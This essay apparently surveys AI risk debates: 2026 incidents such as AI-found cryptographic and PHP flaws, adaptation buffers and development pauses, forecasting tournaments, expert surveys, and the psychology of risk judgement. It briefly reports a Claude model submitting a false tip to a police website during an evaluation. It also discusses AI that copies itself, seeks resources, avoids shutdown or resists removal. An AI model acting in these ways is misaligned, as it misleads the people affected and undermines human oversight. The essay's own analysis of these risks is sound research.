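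Both sides wrongly predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science on its own in early 2029. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026. This is evidence against the view that AI's abilities will grow slowly. It is weaker evidence against the view that AI will spread slowly through society, because mathematicians can check a proof without recruiting patients or building a factory.

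### How quickly people responded in 2026

On July 28, 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that its designers hoped would resist quantum computers. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 to find the attack, according to Constantin (2026, *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*). A cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours, and HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, about 17 hours after the announcement. Qtonic Quantum (2026) cautioned that the 17 hours did not measure how long anyone took to evaluate the attack. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers had helped Anthropic verify the result before the announcement.

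HAWK's designers, who had spent years on it, responded very well. It was also an easy case, because HAWK was only a candidate for an American standard and no working product depended on it (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). Pessimists can point to how quickly the AI succeeded where experts had not. Daan van Gent, who had been working towards a similar attack, told Universiteit Leiden (2026) that only one modest step had been missing.

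In November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack that slightly weakens the mathematics behind two existing encryption standards. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company saw no real-world risk. If someone found a serious flaw in such a standard after banks and phone makers had built it into their products, replacing it would take years. Collingridge's dilemma applies here too, since HAWK was easy to abandon only because nobody used it yet.

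PHP is a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. On October 21, its developers issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, SC Media UK reported in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

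Optimists can say that defenders found the flaws first and that nobody had reported mass attacks by then. But a fix protects only the sites whose owners install it, and attackers needed at most five days to learn how to exploit the flaws. News of the flaws had also leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Large organisations can arrange this at short notice, but a small shop probably can't.

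The slowest of these responses was to the least harmful incident. In July a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, where it was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) covered the incident, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic later suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Optimists can fairly say that Anthropic learned from an incident that did little harm. But the delay happened even though Anthropic had built the model and was better placed than almost anyone to notice what it did. In the invented example, two months is 5% of the time available if the harm doubles every six months, but 30% if it doubles monthly.

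Legislators work on a longer timescale. From January 1, 2027, a New York law will require large AI developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois signed a similar law in July 2026 that also takes effect at the start of 2027, but the independent audits it requires begin only in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws are early if AI takes decades to spread, but in the *AI 2027* scenario, superintelligence arrives before the first audit. By September 2027 in that scenario, algorithms improve as much in 72 hours as they ordinarily would in five months. The reporting deadline also helps only once someone has noticed an incident.

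### The interval before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that society can use the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability to respond. She calls this period an "adaptation buffer". At first, only a few companies can afford to build a model that could, for example, help a novice attack a power grid. The cost then falls until almost anyone can. Training a model like GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later a company was offering the same performance for a tenth of that.

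Toner thinks that trying to permanently stop such a capability from spreading would be oppressive and futile. She imagines a world where building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. Because soil contains traces of uranium, governments would eventually have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land. Even existing nuclear controls have been enormously costly, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

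She would rather use the buffer to prepare. Governments could help power companies improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. They could also lengthen the buffer by delaying a capability's wide release or by predicting its arrival further in advance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous model costs $100 million to build at first and that terrorists could afford $100,000. Defenders would have six years if the cost fell tenfold every two years, but eighteen months if it fell tenfold every six months.

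Anthropic created a buffer of this kind in April 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability and let only selected organisations use it to secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) judged the model's ability to exploit flaws to be about seven months ahead of the trend. But on June 9 Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Defenders therefore had about two months before outsiders could use a similar model, and longer only if the safeguards held.

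Three days later the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on July 1. Officials can evidently act within days when they already have the legal power. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, warned that an arbitrary review with unknown standards was unlikely to improve safety reliably, and that reviewing only public releases would miss dangers from models a company uses internally.

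Toner says she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years. She is also much less confident that adaptation would work against an AI that humans had lost control of, because people have long dealt with criminals who have better tools but have never faced machines more capable than themselves. Her proposal is therefore strongest against misuse and does little to answer Yudkowsky and Soares.

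Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, sort the possible responses by when they take effect. People can make a harmful use of AI harder or more expensive, stop it from succeeding, or limit the damage afterwards. If criminals use AI to write convincing emails that trick employees into revealing passwords, a company can hide its staff's contact details, train them to spot the emails, and plant false documents to mislead a thief. Even successful election fraud can sometimes be reversed, since governments have several times rerun elections after finding serious problems.

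The framework is harder to apply to loss of control. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that governments could remove harmful AI systems from important positions, much as competition authorities intervene against companies. That could work if businesses had gradually handed too many decisions to AI, but not if the AI could resist removal.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which people assess a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it worked. They warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them, and note that people took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after they understood them. In the invented example, if each cycle took a year, people would have time for three cycles if the harm doubled every six months, but would not finish one if it doubled every month.

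### Slowing AI to gain time

People can also slow the technology down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments, and that the right choices could make it very small. Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

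The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, estimated that Anthropic's delay of one large training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thought this slightly too low. The estimate comes from a model of how AI will speed up research, so anyone who doubts that model has reason to doubt the estimate. It also measures only the delay in capabilities, and six weeks of work on security may be worth having even if AI advances almost as fast.

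Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop better ones. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout a period of rapid self-improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposes as a legal requirement, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These waits have a larger effect than the single six-week delay because they recur with each new model and interrupt the cycle in which AI improves AI.

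Lifland thinks people need many years to respond to AI, and recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while negotiating a slowdown with China. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could not slow down alone for much longer than that without losing its lead.

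## What studies of forecasters have found

Twice since 2022, researchers have brought together optimists and pessimists about AI and given them weeks or months to persuade one another. Their forecasts hardly changed, but the studies show fairly precisely what the two sides disagree about, and the answers to some of the smaller questions they forecast are now known.

### The tournament of 2022

The psychologist Philip Tetlock became known for scoring the predictions of political experts, many of which were too vague to be proved wrong. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, explains that Tetlock addressed this by tying each forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Tetlock's later studies identified "superforecasters", generalists with a proven record of accuracy, mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two. Harford points out that waiting is an unsatisfactory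 way to test a forecast that everyone will die.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, had 169 forecasters debate their forecasts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar counted 80 superforecasters and 89 experts who worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters then discussed theirs with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, before they all joined mixed teams and finally read another team's arguments.

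Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward participants for accuracy, so the organisers also rewarded them for predicting what other participants would forecast. The idea is that someone with a good argument should expect others to be persuaded by it. But this method also rewards people for knowing what the group believes, whether or not the group is right.

The table gives the median chances of human extinction by 2100 at the end of the tournament.

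| Cause of extinction | Superforecasters | Experts on that cause |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% |

Four months of discussion did not bring the groups meaningfully closer. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Ezra Karger and other organisers of the tournament wrote that this is puzzling if people weigh evidence as an ideal statistician would, since each side should have treated the other's opinion as evidence. The result is easier to explain if people look for support for what they already think, and feel freer to do so when nobody will score their forecasts for decades.

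The table does not confirm the suspicion that people who fear AI fear everything. Experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters for each danger, and the ratio was far larger for engineered pathogens than for AI, but the experts on pathogens and the experts on AI were mostly different people. Their higher estimates could equally mean that experts know more about their subjects, or that people choose to study what already frightens them. Experts and superforecasters gave almost the same chance of extinction from natural disasters such as asteroids (about 0.004%), which would be unexpected if experts were gloomy in general. Karger and colleagues also found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

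Even if the same people did worry about every kind of catastrophe, it would be hard to tell why. A gloomy temperament would produce that pattern, but someone who expects AI to become very powerful also has a reason to raise their estimate of the risk from engineered plagues, because AI could help to make them.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject, AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. (The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in December 2025.) Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were experts worried about AI, whom the organisers found through the effective altruism movement and the staff of Open Philanthropy,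 a foundation that funded the study.

The sceptics and worried experts had eight weeks to read, argue online and talk by video about whether AI would, by 2100, cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert 31. The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median worried expert's fell from 25% to 20%.

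Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Disbelief in powerful AI does not explain it either. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and worried experts 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work.

The researchers traced the disagreement to four other expectations:

- how long it will take for AI to far exceed humans at everything that matters
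- how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to human extinction
- whether killing every living human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI
- how adequately society will respond to the danger

Rosenberg and colleagues did not work out how much of the gap each of these explains, and with 22 people they could hardly have done so. But some evidence suggests that the last one matters. Six of the worried experts lowered their forecasts during the project. Three of them cited a change in society rather than in the technology, saying that policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

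The two sides also disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median worried expert said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450. Their forecasts were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population or very low human well-being. The worried experts gave a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one of these outcomes, and the sceptics gave 30%. So the sceptics were not especially confident that people would manage AI well, but they mostly thought that a failure would take longer and would probably leave survivors.

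Several of the sceptics disliked that label. One wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying is 1% or 25%, since "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'".

### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's beliefs about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a model able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said they would take such a finding seriously. The worried experts would relax somewhat if years passed without one. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of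 sceptic and worried expert from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

No single question could easily have done much better, because a person's present forecast is already an average of what they would believe if the answer were yes and what they would believe if it were no, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. In an example from the study, a worried expert who forecasts a 25% risk gives a 20% chance to some reassuring event. If it happens, the forecast falls to 6.2%, and if it does not, it rises to 29.7%. The weighted average of those two forecasts is 25%, so the expert expects no change on average.

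If two people disagree about how likely the crux is, each can expect the *other's* forecast to move. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worried expert gives a 60% chance that testers will find the dangerous abilities. The expert's forecast of catastrophe is now 25%, and would rise to 30% if testers found them and fall to 17.5% if they did not. A sceptic gives the same finding a 20% chance, and has a forecast of 1% that would rise to 5% if testers found them and fall to 0% if they did not. The gap between the two forecasts is 24 percentage points. The expert expects the sceptic to end up at 3% on average, which would reduce the gap to 22 points. The sceptic expects the expert to end up at 20% on average, which would reduce it to 19. If both had given the crux the same chance, neither would expect the gap to shrink.

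Because the two sides agreed about the near future, their dispute would be hard to settle by 2030. Learning the much-debated economic effects of AI over the next few years would do little to change either side's mind. The questions most likely to sway each side were also mostly different. The worried experts wanted to know about progress in alignment, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and AI systems that visibly sought power. Both sides would also learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this was probably because people expect their peers to respond to good evidence, though people might also just follow their friends.

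Behind all this were different reference classes. The sceptics started from a world that usually changes slowly. The worried experts started from what happened to other large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary offered a plain explanation, which is that people predicting a break with history need an argument for it, while people predicting no break can point to the record. Another replied that an argument which fails to move a group chosen for accurate predictions is probably not good enough. That reply has some force, but it assumes that skill at predicting elections or wars a year ahead carries over to AI in 2100. (The institute also noticed hints of personality differences between the groups.)

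### Who was right about the short run

Thirty-eight of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had resolved when the organisers checked in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the outcomes with the forecasts. Both groups had greatly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the chances they had assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

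| Result | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on every row. If the four results were independent, the experts' forecasts would make the whole set about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' forecasts would. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so it is fairer to count them as one big surprise. A reader who had trusted both groups equally about the pace of AI should now trust the experts a good deal more.

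By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines for capturing carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected rapid change both here and with a technology that might kill people, which made them more hopeful than the superforecasters about technology meant to save people and more frightened of the dangerous one.

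Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and subject experts were almost equally accurate. Individually, neither group beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Taking the median of many forecasts made them much more accurate, but still no better than extrapolating current trends.

Participants' accuracy on short-run questions, such as those about hydrogen and benchmarks, was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. It therefore did not show whom to believe about the long run, as the organisers had hoped it would. The tournament could easily have missed a weak relationship, because it had only 38 such questions, and many were about slow trends or unlikely events that did not occur. Still, anyone who cites the superforecasters' record as a reason to accept their 0.38% estimate is relying on a link that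 the tournament did not find.

People who expected fast progress also did better in later scoring. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looks at a survey in which three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their median forecasts for tests of AI's ability to do AI research were mostly accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. None of this tests beliefs about whether governments will cope, which many optimists rely on in their forecasts.

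### The 2026 expert panel

Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, with members of the public for comparison. By the spring of 2026 the superforecasters' expectations for AI progress had largely caught up with the experts'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median dates of 2047 from superforecasters and 2050 from experts for AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work, if it comes this century. If superforecasters still give lower chances of catastrophe than worried experts do, expecting slower AI progress is becoming a poor explanation for the difference.

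The panel made its most relevant forecasts in a survey that ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. Panelists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts assuming that AI in 2030 is a capable assistant (the slow case) and assuming that it can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks (the rapid case). Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' forecasts without either assumption and forecasts that four leading AI models made in September.

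| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, no assumption | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The rapid case is the most informative one for the dispute about society, because it rules out relying on AI progress to stall. Even if AI is as good as the best humans by 2030, the median expert gives a 90% chance that it will cause no such catastrophe this century. That confidence must rest on something else, such as alignment, the practical difficulty of killing 800 million people, or society's response. Evan Hubinger sees far more risk, putting the chance of outright extinction within ten years at more than 10%.

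In their written explanations, optimistic and pessimistic panellists agreed that faster progress would raise the risk by leaving less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would follow, with some expecting smaller disasters to frighten governments into requiring protections before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The panel thought smaller disasters were likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The public gave 35%. Yet in the earlier survey, 69.8% of superforecasters had said that AI's overall effect on the United States over twenty years would be positive, compared with 42% of the public. Superforecasters apparently expect accidents but also expect people to get through them, roughly as optimists say happened with steam boilers.

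The panel gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Forecasts of government behavior can depend a great deal on how the question is worded. The American government's June order against Anthropic's models, for example, did not count because it came after their release.

Survey findings can also depend on how researchers report the answers. In an early survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists what share of the panel would later say that AI progress had been rapid, then presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. But a panellist who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would answer 23%, even while believing there was almost no chance that most of the panel would choose it. After a critic noticed the error, the institute corrected both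 its report and its post *Introducing LEAP*.

### Surveys of AI researchers and other experts

The worried experts in the 2023 study came from a small social world, so it matters what ordinary AI researchers think. AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, has surveyed them several times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences and journals. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes the group's next survey, carried out in 2024 and released in 2026. More than half of its 1,580 researchers gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

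Alexander cites this to show that fear of AI is not a marketing trick by AI companies, since most of the respondents were academics. It is good evidence for that, but weaker evidence about the size of the risk, because small changes in wording change the answers a lot. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the chance that future AI advances would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others for the chance that this would happen *because humans could not control* advanced AI, and the median was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' complaints about the framing of the question, and this inconsistency lends those complaints some support.

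In the same survey, about two-thirds of the researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

Results also change with the definition of disaster. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) reported a study whose respondents estimated a 20% chance that AI would do something catastrophic within five years, such as causing a million deaths. The expert panel's 0.3% by 2030 is for an event about 800 times as deadly, so the two figures may not conflict much. The newspaper's headline misreported the 20% probability as "one in five" scientists.

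Experts on government are pessimistic about how governments are responding to AI, but they don't necessarily expect catastrophe. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (July 2026) reports that foreign policy experts agreed on little except that governments were failing to keep pace with AI. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most of the national security professionals surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, supported that survey.

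In the 2025 paper *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two clusters, those who saw AI as a tool that people can control and those who saw it as an agent that people cannot control. Of the respondents, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid being switched off. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

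Field suggests that explaining the concepts might therefore help. It might, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so their concern could have come before their knowledge. The 2023 collaboration is a better test. Its sceptics came to understand the arguments but hardly changed their forecasts.

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak used language models to break arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's interview podcast into separate premises. The speakers disagreed little about moral values. On existential risk, they differed mainly over cause and effect, namely whether a complex system does what its designers intend or develops behaviour that nobody planned. The researchers relate this to how far each side trusts human reason to foresee and control things. Charles Perrow and the Berkeley researchers had much the same argument about nuclear plants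 and aircraft carriers. Podcast guests are not a random sample, and the reasons they give in an interview may not be the ones behind their forecasts, but the finding fits the other studies.

### Whether the numbers can guide anyone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore these forecasts. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they make much the same objection as Jake Gold, that a probability of extinction from AI is only a personal judgement, because there are no past cases to count and no tested theory like the one astronomers use for asteroid impacts. They add that a government should justify restrictions with reasons that the people restricted could accept, and that somebody else's hunch does not meet this standard.

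They also argue that nobody can show skill at forecasting rare disasters, because mistakes about small risks hardly affect the usual scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Forecasting 50% for events with a true chance of 60% adds 0.01 to the score on average. Forecasting 1% for events with a true chance of 0.1% is a tenfold error, but it adds only about 0.00008. A superforecaster could therefore exaggerate or understate every small risk tenfold and keep an excellent record. Other scoring rules penalize such errors more, but detecting them would still take hundreds of comparable events.

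John Mueller remarks that a forecast of 10% is not refuted if the event doesn't happen. That is true, but the non-event is still weak evidence against the forecast. Someone who now thinks Hubinger's 10% and a sceptic's 0.1% are equally likely to be right should be about 53% confident in the sceptic if humanity is still here in 2036. The test is also one-sided, because if Hubinger's fear came true, nobody would be left to count it against the sceptic's forecast.

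The best reply to Mueller is to ask the same forecasters about events that happen often enough to be counted. The institute's dashboard of forecasts by AI models does this for losses from cyberattacks, epidemics and misbehaving AI, at several levels of severity. If people who expect catastrophe also overestimate deaths from small incidents, their error will be visible within a few years. That would not prove them wrong about extinction, because the largest disasters may have different causes from the small ones.

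Comparisons between forecasts may also be more reliable than the individual probabilities. The experts' estimates for 2050, 5% with rapid AI progress and 1% with slow progress, could both be badly wrong. But if the same bias affects both, the fivefold difference could still be roughly right, and a government deciding whether to slow AI down needs that difference more than the probabilities themselves. However, forecasters' skill at making such comparisons is also untested. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the kinds on which their accuracy is still unknown.

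Some people would replace the single estimate of catastrophic risk with forecasts on many narrower questions. *Future Indices* (2020), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes one such method. Analysts start with a question too broad to score, identify measurable trends that bear on it, and have a crowd forecast those trends. For AI, these might include how long companies take to report incidents or how many hospitals have tested backups. Such forecasts would help officials whatever they thought about extinction, but the institute's search for cruxes showed that they would not settle the larger argument.

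Harford is more doubtful that numbers are the right place to start. He retells a story about a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not think seriously about whether the computing would happen on mainframes or on laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a minister who had only a perfectly accurate figure for P(doom) would not know what to protect.

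How much a forecaster's estimate matters depends on the decision. Requiring companies to report dangerous incidents imposes little burden, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.12% can support it as readily as someone who puts it at 20%. Support for a long pause depends more on the estimate. In the earlier calculation, on the assumptions most generous to AI, a year's delay was worthwhile only if it cut the chance of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points. The median sceptic's entire estimate is smaller than that, so no delay could achieve it, while for the median worried expert, removing a twentieth of the risk would be more than enough.

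## What temperament does to judgements of risk

People who have studied the same arguments about AI, and can summarise each other's views fairly, still give probabilities of catastrophe that differ more than a hundredfold. In the first lecture of *Pragmatism* (1907), the American philosopher and psychologist William James attributed similarly stubborn disagreements in the history of philosophy largely to a clash of temperaments. Philosophers give only impersonal reasons for their conclusions, James wrote, because nobody accepts temperament as a reason. But he thought a philosopher's temperament gives him "a stronger bias than any of his more strictly objective premises".

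James divided thinkers into the "tender-minded", who go by principles and are usually optimistic, and the "tough-minded", who go by facts and are usually pessimistic. This division fits the AI dispute poorly. When the Forecasting Research Institute brought the two sides together in 2023, the pessimists were more willing to trust long theoretical arguments, while the more hopeful sceptics wanted facts. James's general claim, that temperament sways thinkers more than reasons do, may still be right. Psychologists have since collected considerable evidence that moods, dispositions and loyalties affect people's judgements of risk. They have much less evidence that these outweigh reasons, particularly among people who study a danger for a living.

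### Optimism about one's own future

In the best-known study, *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought they were more likely than others to experience the good events, such as owning a home, and less likely to experience the bad ones, such as an early heart attack. This looks like a mistake, because the students in a class can't, on average, have better chances than their classmates.

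In a second experiment, Weinstein asked students to list whatever affected their own chances, then gave the lists to other students. Those who read them became less optimistic, though some of the bias remained. Apparently the readers had partly forgotten that other people have advantages too.

Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events: a cautionary note*, objected that people with no bias can produce the same pattern of answers as unrealistic optimists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of a class will get some disease, and that every student knows whether they will. Asked to rate their risk from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely), 95% truthfully answer −3 and 5% answer +3. The average answer is −2.7, which looks like optimism even though every student is right. A fair scale would have to let the students who will get the disease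 answer that their risk is twenty times the average.

Many of the misfortunes in such questionnaires are rare, so the objection applies widely. *Egocentrism and focalism in unrealistic optimism (and pessimism)* reports that people thought themselves more likely than average to experience common events and less likely to experience rare ones, whether the events were good or bad. They were therefore too pessimistic about common misfortunes, which an optimistic temperament would not explain. Researchers later ran five studies designed to avoid the statistical problems and found no optimism. Their participants even rated severe outcomes as more likely than neutral ones.

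People may exaggerate the chance of extinction because it would be so terrible, as an optimist might argue, but that last result doesn't show that they do, because the participants were judging personal misfortunes. Weinstein's students thought that bad things would happen mostly to other people, but nobody can expect to be spared by an event that kills everyone. Pollsters also regularly find people who are cheerful about their own lives and gloomy about their country, a difference that Steven Pinker discusses in *Enlightenment Now* as the "optimism gap".

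In a 2011 study by the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and two colleagues, nineteen people lay in a brain scanner and estimated their chances of suffering 80 misfortunes, such as Alzheimer's disease or a robbery. After each estimate they saw how often the event happens to people like them, and later they estimated again. They changed their estimates more when the figure was lower than they had guessed than when it was higher. The researchers called this "a marked asymmetry in belief updating", as quoted in *Interesting article about optimism*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

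Critics replied that sensible people could seem to ignore bad news in this experiment. Suppose someone correctly believes that the average risk of lung disease is 10%, and puts their own at 5% because they don't smoke. The experimenters then show them the average and count it as bad news, since 10% is more than 5%, but the person has learned nothing and has no reason to change their answer. Sharot's group later asked participants to guess the average as well, and still found the asymmetry. In 2022, however, Jason Burton and colleagues found a similar asymmetry for events that were neither good nor bad, which suggests that the method can produce the pattern without any optimism.

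If the effect is real, both sides of the AI debate should become more optimistic over time, as each accepts reassuring news and discounts the rest. The forecasters of 2023 did not clearly do this, since the worried experts' median risk estimate fell during the project but the sceptics' rose slightly.

### Feelings about a technology

The riskier people think a technology is, the less useful they usually think it is. Yet among technologies that survive, one might expect the riskier ones to be more useful, because those that are both dangerous and useless tend to disappear. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), the psychologists Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and two colleagues argued that people derive both judgements from a general feeling about the technology. Someone who likes nuclear power, for example, will think it both useful and safe.

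They tested this by telling people about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology. Participants who read that nuclear power had large benefits tended to lower their estimate of its risks, although they had read nothing about the risks. When the researchers made some participants answer quickly, judgements of risk and benefit became more strongly opposed, as we would expect if people rely more on feeling when they have less time to think.

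Feelings about AI probably affect how dangerous the public thinks it is. Someone who enjoys using a chatbot may conclude that AI is safe, and someone whose employer has replaced them with one may be more ready to believe that it will kill everybody. Such feelings don't explain AI researchers' worries well. Many researchers expect both very large benefits and a serious risk of extinction from AI, but a single good or bad feeling about it should raise one of those estimates and lower the other.

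Two unpleasant feelings can also have opposite effects on judgements of risk. In *Fear, Anger, and Risk* (2001), Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found that fearful people made pessimistic estimates of risk, while angry people made optimistic ones, much like happy people. They argued that fearful people feel that events are uncertain and out of their control, whereas angry people feel sure who is to blame and able to do something about it.

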